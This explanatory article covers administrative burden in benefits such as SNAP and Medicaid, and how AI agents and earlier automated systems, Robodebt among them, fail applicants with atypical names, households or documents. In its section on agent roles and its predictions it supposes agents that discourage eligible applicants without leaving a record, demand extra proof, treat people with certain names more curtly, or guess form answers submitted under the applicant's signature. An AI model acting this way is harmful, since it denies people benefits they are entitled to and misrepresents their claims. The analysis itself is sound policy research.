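# Administrative burden and AI agents that fail people with atypical circumstances

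## What is administrative burden, and who counts as atypical?

Administrative burden is the effort and distress involved in dealing with an institution, including finding out what it offers, filling in its forms, proving things to it, and coping with stress or shame. Researchers in public administration have studied it mostly in government benefits, where paperwork affects which eligible people receive food, health insurance or cash. Agencies, charities and applicants can now hand parts of that paperwork to an AI agent, a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that can converse and also act, for example by searching, filling in a form or updating a case. Such an agent may well save most people time, but it can give a wrong answer or request a nonexistent document when someone's name, documents, family, income or legal status is one the service did not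 expect.

### The three costs

Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) introduced the standard division of administrative burden into three costs in their article *Administrative Burden*. Herd and Moynihan (2018) applied it to voting, immigration, taxes and health insurance, among other things, in a book with the same main title.

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and what to do. A worker who earns too little to have to file a US tax return may never hear of the tax credit that the government pays only to low earners who file. Compliance costs are the time, money and effort spent on forms, documents, interviews and repeated contacts, such as an afternoon on hold to ask about a missing pay stub. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of autonomy that the process causes, such as when a shopper paying with food benefits feels the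 rest of the queue watching.

In practice the three run together. A confusing letter takes effort to understand, sends its reader off to find a document, and worries them in the meantime. They are still worth separating, because a change to a service can lower one and leave the others alone. Moynihan and colleagues went through the changes that three governors of Wisconsin made to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, and marked which costs each change touched. Placing eligibility staff in community centres, clinics and schools lowered all three, by their reckoning. Making workers prove that they had no access to insurance through an employer raised all three, until the state replaced the proof with a database check. (The marks are the researchers' judgement, not measurements of what applicants felt.)

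Herd and Moynihan distinguish two ways to relieve people of administrative burden. An institution can drop a demand, for example by taking someone's word that they are a citizen. Or it can keep the demand and do the work itself, as with that database check, where an eligibility worker looks the person up. Automation mostly offers the second kind of relief. Its weakness, which matters a great deal for unusual cases, is that the lookup only helps if the database lists the person under the name the worker types in.

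Administrative burden is different from red tape and sludge. *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2022) quotes Barry Bozeman's definition of red tape as rules that take effort to comply with but do nothing for their purpose. A sensible rule can still be a burden. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) uses "sludge" to mean "excessive or unjustified frictions", so calling something sludge implies a negative judgment that calling it a burden does not.

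Research on sludge covers private firms as well as the state, while research on administrative burden has mostly covered the state. In *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality*, Martin, Delaney and Doyle (2022) argue for counting both, since a long form or a long wait burdens a person about as much whoever imposes it. Their survey of 2,243 UK adults found that people spend about an hour a day on administrative tasks. Bills, purchases and savings took the most time on average, while benefits, debt and tax had the highest emotional costs. The three costs should therefore describe dealings with a bank or an insurer reasonably well, but it is less clear whether findings about their size also apply there. In *Experiences of Administrative Burden in Context*, Bækgaard, Martin and Petersen (2025) note that the evidence comes mostly from Western countries and social policies, so they surveyed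 about 10,000 people in five countries, including Mexico and South Korea.

### The requirement and the experience

Scholars have used "burden" both for what the state does and for what people go through as a result. Bækgaard and Tankink (2022) argue in *Administrative Burden* that this confusion has drawn attention away from how state actions lead to people's experiences. According to Halling (2023) in *Administrative Burdens*, they propose calling laws, rules, requirements and official practices "state actions" and treating people's experience of them, the burden, separately.

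A Danish case shows how much a requirement on paper can differ from its effect in practice. From July 2018, Denmark required immigrants who had lived there for more than three years to pay for their own interpreters in health care. Halling used population registers to compare immigrants just under the three-year limit with those just over it, and found that those who had to pay did not use their doctors any less. Halling suggests that doctors softened the requirement, because the rules let a relative interpret whenever the doctor classes the medical issue as uncomplicated. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot show whether doctors did this.

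The rules alone therefore don't show how heavy the burden is. The same requirement can burden two people very differently, and an intermediary between the rule and the person can increase or reduce that burden without changing the rule. Until recently, that intermediary was nearly always a human.

### Atypical relative to what?

Every service has a default case, the applicant its designers had in mind when they wrote the rules, laid out the form and connected the databases. Atypical circumstances are facts about a person that do not fit these rules, forms or data. Because the mismatch is with a particular service, the same person can be typical in one system and atypical in another.

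Under the expanded US Child Tax Credit of 2021, for example, families who had filed a recent tax return received monthly payments automatically, while families who had not filed, generally because their incomes were too low to require it, had to apply (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023, *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation*). A family with no tax return was an exception for the tax authority but would be typical at a food assistance office.

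People can also become atypical because an agency changes its rules, even if nothing in their own lives changes. Herd and Moynihan write that a Texas state agency stopped accepting a common and secure Mexican identity card in 2010, and that Mexican nationals who had a child in Texas then found it harder to get the child's birth certificate.

The default case may also cover only a minority of people. Herd and Moynihan cite an estimate that about 40 percent of US taxpayers have finances simple enough for the tax authority to calculate their bill in advance. A service built around that calculation would suit those taxpayers well, but most taxpayers would fall outside its default case. More often, the exceptions form a long tail of circumstances that are each rare but together affect a substantial share of people.

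Wrongful denial means refusing, ending or discouraging a claim to which the person is entitled. For example, the rule may cover someone who is refused because the form has no box for their answer or because two databases spell their name differently. To the applicant, this can look exactly like a refusal that is correct, even if harsh, because the rule itself excludes them.

### Sari applies for food assistance

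The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance benefit, gives low-income households money for groceries. Much of the direct evidence on burdens and on AI agents comes from SNAP. The US Department of Agriculture oversees the programme and states run it under federal rules, though in ten states counties administer it, according to CWS's *Federal Food Assistance Eligibility Changes Impacting Refugees and Immigrants* (2025).

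The eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households* sets out federal rules for assessing households, not individuals. A household is usually a person living alone, or a group who live together and customarily buy food and prepare meals together. Some people count as one household even if they eat separately, such as spouses, or an adult and a child under 18 who is not their own but lives under their parental control. To apply, a household files a form, goes through an interview and has certain information verified. The form can be a paper or online document or a recorded conversation, which creates a possible use for software that talks. Each state may apply its own policy to living arrangements that the rules do not clearly address, provided it does so fairly and consistently.

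Sari, an invented applicant, has a single legal name. Her passport lists "Sari" as a surname and leaves the given name blank, her work permit reads "FNU Sari" (for "first name unknown"), and one of the delivery apps she works for lists her as "Sari Sari". She looks after her nine-year-old nephew, a US citizen who depends on her entirely, and no court has ever made an order about his care. Her asylum application is pending. Two delivery apps pay her, in amounts that change from week to week.

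Only her legal status disqualifies her. The Food and Nutrition Service's October 2025 memorandum, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Implementation of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, limits eligibility to US citizens and nationals, lawful permanent residents, Cuban and Haitian entrants, and citizens of three Pacific states that have compacts with the US. People with pending asylum claims are not on the list, and even those who have been granted asylum no longer qualify on that ground.

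Sari's nephew is a citizen, so he can receive SNAP if the case meets the other tests. The federal test of parental control is whether the child depends on the adult, financially or otherwise, and it mentions no court order. But MassLegalHelp's *Who cannot be a separate SNAP household?*, a legal aid guide for Massachusetts, explains that a relative caring for a child under 18 must be in the case with the child, and so must that relative's income. So the right answer to "Can I get SNAP?" is roughly that Sari can't get it for herself but quite possibly can for her nephew, and that her income will count.

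Sari faces a high learning cost in reaching that answer. If she asks whether asylum seekers qualify, she may be correctly told no and stop looking before anyone mentions the boy. If she gets further, she has to learn that she doesn't need guardianship papers for this purpose, though other offices may well have asked her for them. She also has to learn that she can file immediately with only a name, an address and a signature, and complete the rest later.

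Sari's compliance costs begin with the first box on the form. It requires a first name and a last name, so she has to invent an answer. Whatever she types will disagree with at least one of her documents, and the agency uses computer matching to check what applicants report. She must then report her monthly income. A salaried neighbour would copy a figure from a pay stub, but Sari has to download weeks of statements from two apps and add them up, knowing that next month will be different. Each discrepancy can bring another letter and another call, and she loses deliveries if she takes a call during the dinner rush.

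Applying also has psychological costs. An adult in the household must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the application is true, including what it states about the citizenship and immigration status of the members applying, but Sari has just made up a first name. The form also carries a notice that the state may check the status of "applicant household members" with the immigration service, which may also be deciding her asylum claim. The notice arguably does not concern her, because she is applying only for her nephew, but she would have to be confident at reading regulations to rely on that, and it would be understandable if she gave up.

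The neighbour faces the same form, interview and verification as Sari. Only one of Sari's four unusual facts, her immigration status, changes who is eligible. Her name and irregular pay cause problems with the form and the matching, and the missing court order causes a problem only if somebody wrongly asks for it.

### Whose agent is it?

An AI agent could play one of three roles in this application, and its role determines which parts of the administrative burden it can change. It could act for the institution, as an assistant on the agency's website that answers questions and checks uploads. It could help a caseworker, either an agency employee who handles the file or an adviser at a nonprofit. Or it could act for Sari, on her own phone.

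| Agent's role | Learning costs | Compliance costs | Psychological costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for the institution | Can explain who qualifies, or turn an eligible person away | Can fetch proof from records, accept alternatives if the agency allows it, or demand more | Can spare a person an awkward conversation, or leave them arguing with a machine |
| Assists a caseworker | Can help the caseworker find the right rule, which reaches the applicant as advice | Can cut repeat requests, or flag a harmless mismatch as a problem | Works mainly through how the caseworker then treats the person |
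| Acts for the applicant | Can search the rules and translate them | Can gather statements, fill in forms and track deadlines, but cannot change what the agency accepts | Can reassure, or add worry about errors and about who sees the data |

The table is an inference from research on human go-betweens, who can reduce burdens or add to them. Moynihan and colleagues cite studies in which unions and tax preparers raised the number of people claiming benefits by giving them relevant information. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues say that third parties can also make things worse, and that for-profit providers sometimes have an incentive to make benefits hard to reach. An agent's behaviour will presumably also follow the interests of whoever sets it up. States' interests are changing because, from fiscal year 2028, a state's share of SNAP benefit costs will depend on its rate of payment errors, according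 to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions from the One Big Beautiful* bill. This gives states a reason to set their agents to ask for more proof, which would first affect people with untidy documents.

An agent in the first position has the most power over Sari's case, because the institution can let it accept "FNU Sari" and "Sari" as one person. It can also harm her without leaving much of a record. If it tells her that asylum seekers do not qualify and she closes the page, there is no application, no refusal letter and nothing to appeal.

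An agent that turns Sari's account into a case summary could easily leave out her distress, and the caseworker might then do less to help her. In a survey experiment with 1,048 Danish caseworkers in unemployment services, Halling and a co-author found that when clients expressed psychological costs, caseworkers lowered their demands on them and made an extra effort to help. The caseworkers were responding to written scenarios, so they may act differently with real clients.

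Sari's own agent would act in her interest but have the least authority. It could assemble her earnings statements in minutes and draft a note explaining the three versions of her name, but it couldn't make the agency's system accept the note. If it guessed at an answer on the form, the guess would be submitted under her signature.

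## What happens to people when burdens rise or fall?

An agency's records start with an application, so they can't show how many eligible people gave up before applying, as Sari might. Researchers have instead compared what happened to similar groups of people who faced heavier or lighter burdens. Their studies involve letters, phone lines and offices rather than AI agents, but they give a fair idea of how much a change in burden matters, and to whom.

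### A letter and someone to call

In 2012, 42 percent of eligible elderly Americans received SNAP, compared with 83 percent of eligible people overall, according to Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019). In 2016, they tested two ways of raising this share, known as take-up, among about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 and over who were on Medicaid, and so probably qualified for SNAP, but did not receive it.

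They assigned these people at random to three groups. The control group received no letter. The letter-only group received a letter telling them that they probably qualified, with the phone number of the state's human services department. The third group received an almost identical letter with the number of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit whose staff filled in the application over the phone, advised on documents and dealt with the state's questions afterwards. The staff spent 47 minutes on average with each caller who went on to apply.

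| Within nine months | No contact | Letter only | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for SNAP | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| Enrolled in SNAP | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Share of applicants rejected | 23% | 27% | 26% |
| Average monthly benefit of those enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |

The letter alone nearly doubled enrolment, so learning costs were probably keeping out many people. But information was not enough for everyone. About 30 percent of people phoned, regardless of which letter they got. Among callers, 60 percent applied when someone helped them, compared with 31 percent when they had to deal with the department themselves.

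The help seems to have worked mainly by getting people to apply, since the state rejected about a quarter of applicants in every group. It may also have improved the applications, but Finkelstein and Notowidigdo point out that help can draw in people with weaker cases, which would hide any improvement. The reasons for rejection are consistent with this. With help, more of the rejected applicants had withdrawn or missed an appointment, and fewer were ineligible.

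About 90 percent of the extra enrolment remained after 23 months. Leaving out a reminder postcard, which cost about 35 cents, cut the response to the letter by around a fifth.

The effect sizes won't carry over directly to other services. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite an experiment with low-income high school students in which information about student aid had no detectable effect, while information plus help with the form raised college enrolment by 8 percentage points. In another experiment, letters about a tax credit for low earners raised claims by 22 percentage points without any help. The effect of help presumably depends on how hard the form is.

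### When the office closes

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied a case in which burdens rose. Between 2000 and 2014, the Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability benefits, closed 118 local offices. Staff in these offices help people file claims and check non-medical requirements such as income, but examiners elsewhere make the medical decision. A closure therefore made it harder to apply without changing the medical test.

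The agency didn't close offices at random, so Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Applications fell by 10 percent, and the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16 percent. Neither had recovered after two years.

The closures did not deter everyone equally:

- Among people who would never have won benefits, applications fell by 5 percent.
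- Among people whom examiners refused at first but who won on appeal, they fell by 34 percent.
- Among people approved straight away whose condition might improve, they fell by 17 percent.
- Among people approved straight away whose condition would not improve, they fell by 3 percent.

Deshpande and Li treat these groups as levels of severity. But the group that shrank most also consists of people who were entitled to benefits even though the first person to read their claim missed it. Many people with atypical circumstances are in much the same position, because their claims are valid but take some explaining. A reasonable guess is that losing access to a helpful member of staff would hit them hard too.

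Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices, only 4 percent to longer drives, and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. Walk-in waits grew by only about five minutes on average and processing times by about three and a half days. Yet applications also fell by almost 5 percent in neighbouring areas, where people's own office had stayed open but become busier.

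### Fewer demands, slightly less stress

Unemployed people who claim benefits in Denmark normally have to apply for several jobs a week, log their activities online, meet caseworkers and take part in job training, and they can lose money if they miss a deadline. On 12 March 2020, as the country went into lockdown, the government suspended all of these demands. In *Reducing Compliance Demands in Government Benefit Programs...*, Bækgaard, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) use the suspension to examine how much of claimants' distress came from the demands.

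The researchers had three sources of evidence. The most reliable was a survey of 784 people on social benefits, the lower tier for people without unemployment insurance. The researchers had randomised the invitation dates before anyone knew of the lockdown, so people who answered before and after the demands were suspended should have been alike. They also compared 2,614 responses from people on unemployment insurance before and after the suspension, but without randomised invitation dates. In April, they surveyed another 996 insured people and told a random half about the suspension before asking how they felt.

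People felt more in control of their lives in all three studies. Stress also fell, though Bækgaard and colleagues call that evidence more mixed, and they found no clear effect on stigma. The statistically significant effects were small, between 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations. They suggest one likely reason is that much of the distress comes from being on benefits and not knowing what comes next, which a pause in the paperwork doesn't fix.

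The pandemic itself could have affected how people felt. Bækgaard and colleagues reply that Danes in general felt worse during the lockdown, and that everyone in the April survey was already living through it. That makes it unlikely that the lockdown produced the relief. The studies can't show which demand hurt most, because all of them stopped at once, or whether the relief would last. The researchers expect larger effects in programmes that carry more stigma, such as SNAP, but they did not test this.

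### Why the same form weighs more on some people

Applying takes money, time, language skills, health and concentration, and people who need benefits tend to be short of several of these. *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues, 2019) concentrates on executive functioning, the mental abilities people use to plan ahead, stay on a task and notice their own mistakes. People with low executive functioning are more likely to put off a dull form, forget an appointment or send the form in with an error.

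Poverty, illness and old age can wear these abilities down, and they are also among the main reasons people turn to the state. Christensen and colleagues call this a "human capital catch-22". They add that a caseworker may mistake a missed deadline for laziness and then be less willing to bend a rule. They built their theory on findings from psychology and did not test the whole causal chain, but direct evidence supports several of its links.

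After the office closures, applications fell by 14 percent among people who had not finished high school and by 5 percent among college graduates. The drop was also larger for people with very low past earnings than for those who had earned over $25,000. The number of people receiving benefits for mental conditions fell by 19 percent, compared with 13 percent for physical conditions. Applications fell by about 11 percent among people who did not speak English and by 6 percent among English speakers, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

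Health has an effect of its own. Bell, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Health in Citizen-State Interactions*, link physical and mental health problems to a heavier experience of burden and lower take-up. Martin and colleagues added an experiment to their UK survey, asking people how likely they would be to apply for a benefit or claim a refund on a phone bill. Some people saw a version with a short form, while others saw one with a long process, a delay or an unpleasant conversation. The harder versions put people off, especially those in poor health. The choices were hypothetical, but the phone bill results suggest that the pattern extends to private companies.

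People with money can avoid many of these problems. Martin and colleagues note that richer people can pay someone else to do their paperwork. In Britain, benefit claimants without a computer have had to wait to use a public one.

### The same email under two names

Officials can also make a process more burdensome for one person than for another who asks for the same thing. In *The Unequal Distribution of Opportunity*, Olsen, Kyhse-Andersen and Moynihan (2020) emailed 1,698 Danish schools, posing as a parent with either a Danish or a Muslim name who wanted to move a child there. Schools directly offered a place to 25 percent of the parents with Danish names and 15 percent of those with Muslim names.

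Olsen and colleagues also looked at replies that gave no final answer. Schools asked the parents with Muslim names for more information and wrote to them in a less welcoming tone. This is harder to spot than a refusal, because a parent who is asked for another document cannot know that a different parent wasn't. The parent may then give up without ever being refused.

Workload may contribute to unequal treatment. Boisen and Ulvgraven (2019) describe an experiment in which Danish teachers read about a boy who might join their class. When he was named Mathias, 54.4 percent thought taking him was a good idea, compared with 44.9 percent when he was named Yousef. The experimenters attribute the gap to teachers' workload. If they are right, relieving staff of routine work could reduce unequal treatment somewhat, although neither experiment tested that.

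Both experiments concern prejudice about a group. The names they used were easy to process, so the results don't show what happens when a form can't handle a name, as with Sari's. A person can have both problems.

### Do hurdles keep out people who don't need the help?

Some of this inconvenience may be useful. Governments can't observe need perfectly, so some people who could manage without a benefit will claim it if claiming is easy. In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that a tiresome application process could deter them. An afternoon in a queue costs a highly paid person more in lost earnings than it costs a poorly paid one, so the better-off stay away and more of the budget reaches the poor, which may justify the time applicants waste.

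Finkelstein and Notowidigdo set out a version of this model that makes the crucial assumption easy to see. Roughly, a person applies if the perceived benefit outweighs the effort:

(1 + ε)B > κΛ + c

Here B is the real benefit, and ε is negative for someone who underestimates it. Λ is the size of the hurdle, κ is how much it burdens a given type of person, and c is any other burden of applying for the individual. Hurdles sort people in the way Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped only if κ is larger for people with high earning power. That is plausible for queues, but for a confusing form, κ may well be larger for people with low earning power. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that, under the same model, the hurdle then drives away the people the programme is for.

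The argument therefore has to be settled case by case, and the results differ. In Indonesia, an experiment by Alatas and colleagues, summarised by Deshpande and Li, made households apply in person for a welfare programme that had previously enrolled them automatically. The households that stayed away were disproportionately richer, as the screening argument predicts.

Evidence from Pennsylvania partly supports the idea that hurdles screen out people who need help less. People who enrolled in SNAP because of the letters were less sick than those who enrolled unprompted. They also qualified for smaller benefits, which means they had higher incomes. The hurdles had evidently been keeping out people who needed SNAP less. But the 70 percent who never phoned looked needier than those who did. The letter and phone line brought in people who were already fairly close to applying, while many of the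 worst-off remained unenrolled. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also estimate that needier people underestimate the benefit by more. If so, the fact that they don't apply is weak evidence that they don't need the money.

The office closures count against the argument that hurdles improve targeting. Deshpande and Li say that a hurdle improves targeting if it raises the share of applicants who qualify. Recipients fell by 16 percent and applicants by 10 percent, so that share fell to 0.84/0.90, or about 93 percent, of its previous level. They estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. But if only the most severely disabled people deserve the benefit, the closures come out as a net gain, because most of those people applied anyway.

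The screening argument looks weak for people with atypical circumstances, though this is an inference, since none of these studies examined them directly. Sari's trouble with a box that requires a first name has nothing to do with how poor she is, because such a hurdle sorts people by how well they fit the form.

A better defence of many burdens is that the agency needs the information. Bækgaard and colleagues stress that compliance demands often serve legitimate purposes, and preventing fraud and error is one of them. Pennsylvania could not work out from its existing records who was eligible for SNAP, because eligibility depends on facts that applicants have to supply. Disability is even harder to assess from records, because the US government collects no data on it outside the claims process. An agency that stopped asking would pay some people wrongly.

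Checking and screening justify different demands, though. Checking requires only the information, while screening works by making people put in effort, whatever information the form requires. If four pay stubs are enough to establish someone's income, the only reason to require a fifth is to deter people.

### How firm the evidence is

*Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Interactions*, by Halling and Bækgaard, reviews 119 articles and working papers written since 2012. It concludes that the research supports the field's main claims: burdens have real consequences, fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and result from choices that governments make. Of the consequences covered here, the effect on take-up has the strongest evidence, since a large randomised trial and a careful study of office closures found effects in the same direction.

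Evidence on psychological costs is more limited. Before the Danish lockdown studies, it came mostly from interviews and case studies, which describe distress well but can't separate the effects of paperwork from those of being poor or out of work.

Burdens do not always make people withdraw. *Perceived Burdens of Interacting with Public Authorities*, based on surveys of 1,460 Danes about the tax and home care authorities, reports that people who perceived heavier burdens were not discouraged from dealing with the authorities and tended to become more active. This may be partly because it is difficult to walk away from a tax authority.

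The main studies sorted people by income, health, education, age or language, but not by whether their name, household or documents fitted the system. The size of the effect on people like Sari is therefore unknown.

### What to expect from services that use AI agents

The predictions below are inferences from research on human help and ordinary paperwork.

An agent that completes the application with someone should raise take-up more than one that only answers questions. The Pennsylvania trial suggests the difference could be large, at least where forms are long. Enrolment tripled in that trial while approval rates hardly changed, which suggests judging such an agent by how many eligible people apply. However, the helpers in the trial were trained people on the phone, and an agent that fills in a form wrongly could do worse than no help.

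Agents will probably miss many of the people who need help most, because someone who doesn't open letters is unlikely to start a chat. An agency that looks only at its agent's conversations would then overestimate how well the agent serves people, since the people it failed to reach don't appear in them.

If an agency uses an agent as a reason to close offices or cut phone staff, the people most likely to drop out are those with little education and those whose claims are valid but not obvious. *Administrative Burden in Digital Self-Service*, a study of financial assistance in Norway, found that moving applications online created new burdens for vulnerable people, who then relied on frontline workers for help. The same evidence on congestion also suggests that if an agent handles simple questions and the agency keeps its staff, queues should shorten for everyone else, and saving even a few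 minutes may matter.

An agent could also reproduce what the Danish schools did without refusing anyone, by asking people with certain names for one more document or answering them more curtly. A check that counts wrong refusals would miss this, so testers would need to send the same case under different names and compare the agent's document requests, tone and decisions.

AI agents are likely to relieve stress only modestly. Suspending every demand on Danish claimants produced only small improvements, and an agent that handles the same demands more smoothly changes less than suspending them does.

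AI agents that make forms easy to complete will weaken any screening the forms provided. Applications will probably rise, including some from people with little need, which would give agencies another reason to ask for extra proof. People whose documents are not in order struggle to supply that proof.

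## How did earlier automated systems fail people who did not fit?

Agencies automated paperwork long before language models existed, often with simple programs that compared two databases or divided one number by another. Some of these programs failed badly, and courts, auditors and researchers have since worked out why. None of the cases below involved an AI agent, but in each one we can identify the designers' assumptions and so tell whether a more capable system would have done better.

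### Why categories always leave someone over

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star was allergic to onions. In the 1991 essay *Power, Technology and the Phenomenology of Conventions*, Star described asking McDonald's for a hamburger without them and waiting much longer than everyone else. It was quicker to take the standard burger and scrape the onions off. The restaurant works well for people who want what it normally sells. Others can often get by, but only by doing extra work that the restaurant has no record of. Adding an onion-free burger to the menu would have helped Star, but not a customer who can't eat a different ingredient.

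Geoffrey Bowker and Star took this further in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a book about classifications such as the international list of diseases. In an ideal classification, one consistent principle sorts everything, no categories overlap, and every case has a place. Bowker and Star argue that no classification in use meets all three conditions. Designers usually add a residual category, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", for cases that fit nowhere else. The "FNU" on Sari's work permit similarly lets a clerk finish the form, but the next office may mistake it for a first name.

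More categories mean fewer leftovers. They also mean a longer form for everybody, so designers have a good reason to stop somewhere.

People can also end up in the wrong category. Bowker and Star give the example of apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned everyone to a racial group and sometimes put members of one family in different groups. In an ordinary service, a wrong category is probably more dangerous than a residual one such as "other", because staff who see "other" know that the case is unusual but have no reason to check a case that a program has filed as standard.

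### An official can rethink the rule first

Officials have traditionally dealt with people who do not fit the categories. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called police officers, teachers, judges and others who deal directly with the public "street-level bureaucrats", and argued that their decisions are in effect the policy. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) extends the idea to software that makes decisions about people.

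Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that an official who meets a new kind of case can notice that it is new, think about what the rule is for, and revise their understanding of it before deciding. The algorithms they discuss are mostly classifiers trained on past examples, so the line between yes and no is already set when the case arrives. The program applies that line, often with high confidence, and its engineers can move it only afterwards, if someone complains or new data comes in.

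After mothers protested in 2008, Facebook made an exception to its nudity rule for photographs of breastfeeding. Its moderators then had to decide whether the exception applied if the baby wasn't actually feeding, or if the child was much older. They could debate the purpose of the exception before deciding, whereas a trained nudity detector removes the photograph or leaves it up without that debate. On YouTube, software blocked advertising on some videos with "transgender" in the title. The advertising came back when the creators removed only that word.

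Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more training data would help much with unusual combinations. If each of Sari's four unusual facts applied to 2 percent of applicants, independently of the others, only about one applicant in six million would have all four. The facts actually tend to go together, so people like Sari are more common than that, but even a very large set of past cases may contain few or none of them.

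Officials' freedom to rethink a rule also has drawbacks. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that street-level bureaucrats have a long history of prejudice, and the Danish schools that asked parents with Muslim names for more information were using this freedom. Officials may also have to break rules to help. *Making the eyes of the state* (Cerna-Aragon and García, 2025) describes Peruvian officials who bent the rules and found workarounds to make a state system fit local conditions.

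### Does the argument still hold for language models?

Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledged that their argument would be weaker if algorithms could change how they decide without feedback or more training, or if they stopped misjudging unfamiliar cases with high confidence. They wrote that a system could take over an official's role only if it showed that it could reflect on what was new about a case and on the consequences of its decision before deciding.

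The first assumption is out of date. A current language model can reason about a case before it answers, without retraining. Given the SNAP rules and Sari's account, it can work out that she doesn't need a court order. It can also ask a question before answering, which the classifiers of 2019 generally could not do.

The worry about confidence is not fully resolved, because a model has to notice that something is unusual before it can reason about it. Sari's question about whether asylum seekers qualify looks ordinary, and nothing in it points to her nephew. A good caseworker at a nonprofit would probably ask who else lives with her, out of habit. Developers can instruct an agent to ask this too, but someone has to think of the question in advance, which was the original problem.

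An official who has settled an unusual case remembers it and may tell a colleague. A language model normally starts the next conversation without that experience, unless the agency stores the decision where the model can look it up. A model that misreads a rule may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of conversations, whereas the mistakes of a thousand officials would vary.

Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, writes that US federal agencies increasingly require officials to evaluate claims through digital systems, whose design can matter as much as the text of the rules. Like the official, an AI agent working through such a system might understand why someone doesn't fit but have nowhere to enter the explanation.

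Software can now reconsider a rule in time, but that ability may not have prevented the large failures of the past, because poor reasoning about individual cases caused few of them.

### Medicaid: one answer for a whole household

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money for Medicaid on condition that they kept people enrolled. Enrolment rose from about 64 million to 86 million. The condition ended in March 2023, and states had to start checking everyone's eligibility again.

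Federal rules require a state to first check reliable data it already has, such as wage records. If the data show that a person still qualifies, the state renews their coverage without contacting them. Otherwise it sends a form, and someone who doesn't return it can lose coverage. The state has to check each individual's eligibility separately, but many states had programmed their computers to check each household as a whole.

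Children can qualify for Medicaid at higher incomes than their parents. *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to states from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, puts the limit for most adults at or below 133 percent of the federal poverty level in most states. The median limit for children, including those in a related children's insurance programme, is 255 percent.

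A mother and son might have an income at 180 percent of the federal poverty level. In almost every state, the data would show that the son still qualifies, so the state should renew his coverage and send a form about his mother only. But a program that assesses the household as a whole can't renew them both, so it sends a form covering both. If nobody returns the form, both lose coverage. The mother may well have guessed that she earns too much and thrown it away, without realising that her son's insurance depended on it.

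When one member of a family had to supply a document, for example about immigration status, relatives lost coverage even though the state already had everything it needed about them.

In September 2023, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) gave an initial count of 30 states and nearly 500,000 people affected. Congress's audit office, GAO (2024), later put the figures at 29 states and about 420,000 people. One of those states had fixed the problem before anyone lost coverage, and the others had reinstated everyone by January 2024.

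The cause was partly a misreading of the rule. Illinois officials told GAO they had not understood the federal guidance to require a separate check for each person, and the state's system followed their reading. Some other states also wrongly believed they were complying.

CMS ordered states to pause the affected cancellations, restore coverage from the date it ended, and correct their systems. Some states were still doing the individual checks by hand in April 2024. In a later bulletin, CMS gave states until 31 December 2026 to comply with all the renewal rules.

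The problem could return as Medicaid renewals become more frequent. From January 2027, most adults in states that expanded Medicaid must renew every six months instead of once a year, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Guidance on Medicaid Eligibility Redeterminations*. HFMA, a healthcare finance association, reports that CMS acknowledges there may be more difficult cases in which members of a household renew on different schedules.

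No single unit of assessment is right for every service. SNAP assesses households and Medicaid assesses individuals, so an agent that applies either programme's logic to the other will make mistakes.

### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Australia works out unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, based on what a person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt looked for people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how it worked:

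1. The program took a person's employment income for the whole year from tax office records.
2. It spread the total evenly over the year's fortnights.
3. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they didn't, it demanded repayment.

A student might earn A$26,000 in a full-time job from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then stop work, start a course and claim a student benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year, so the program treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. Deanna Amato had moved from work to study in much the same way. Her test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

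The calculation was right only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, and hardly anyone on these benefits did. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, and summarised the results on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, and the highest share for any payment was between 5 and 10 percent. Governments had changed the benefit rules more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work.

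According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of those people may have received too much, but averaging can't show which. The demands went back as far as 2010–11, so people had to find payslips from casual jobs they had left years before. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and some died by suicide.

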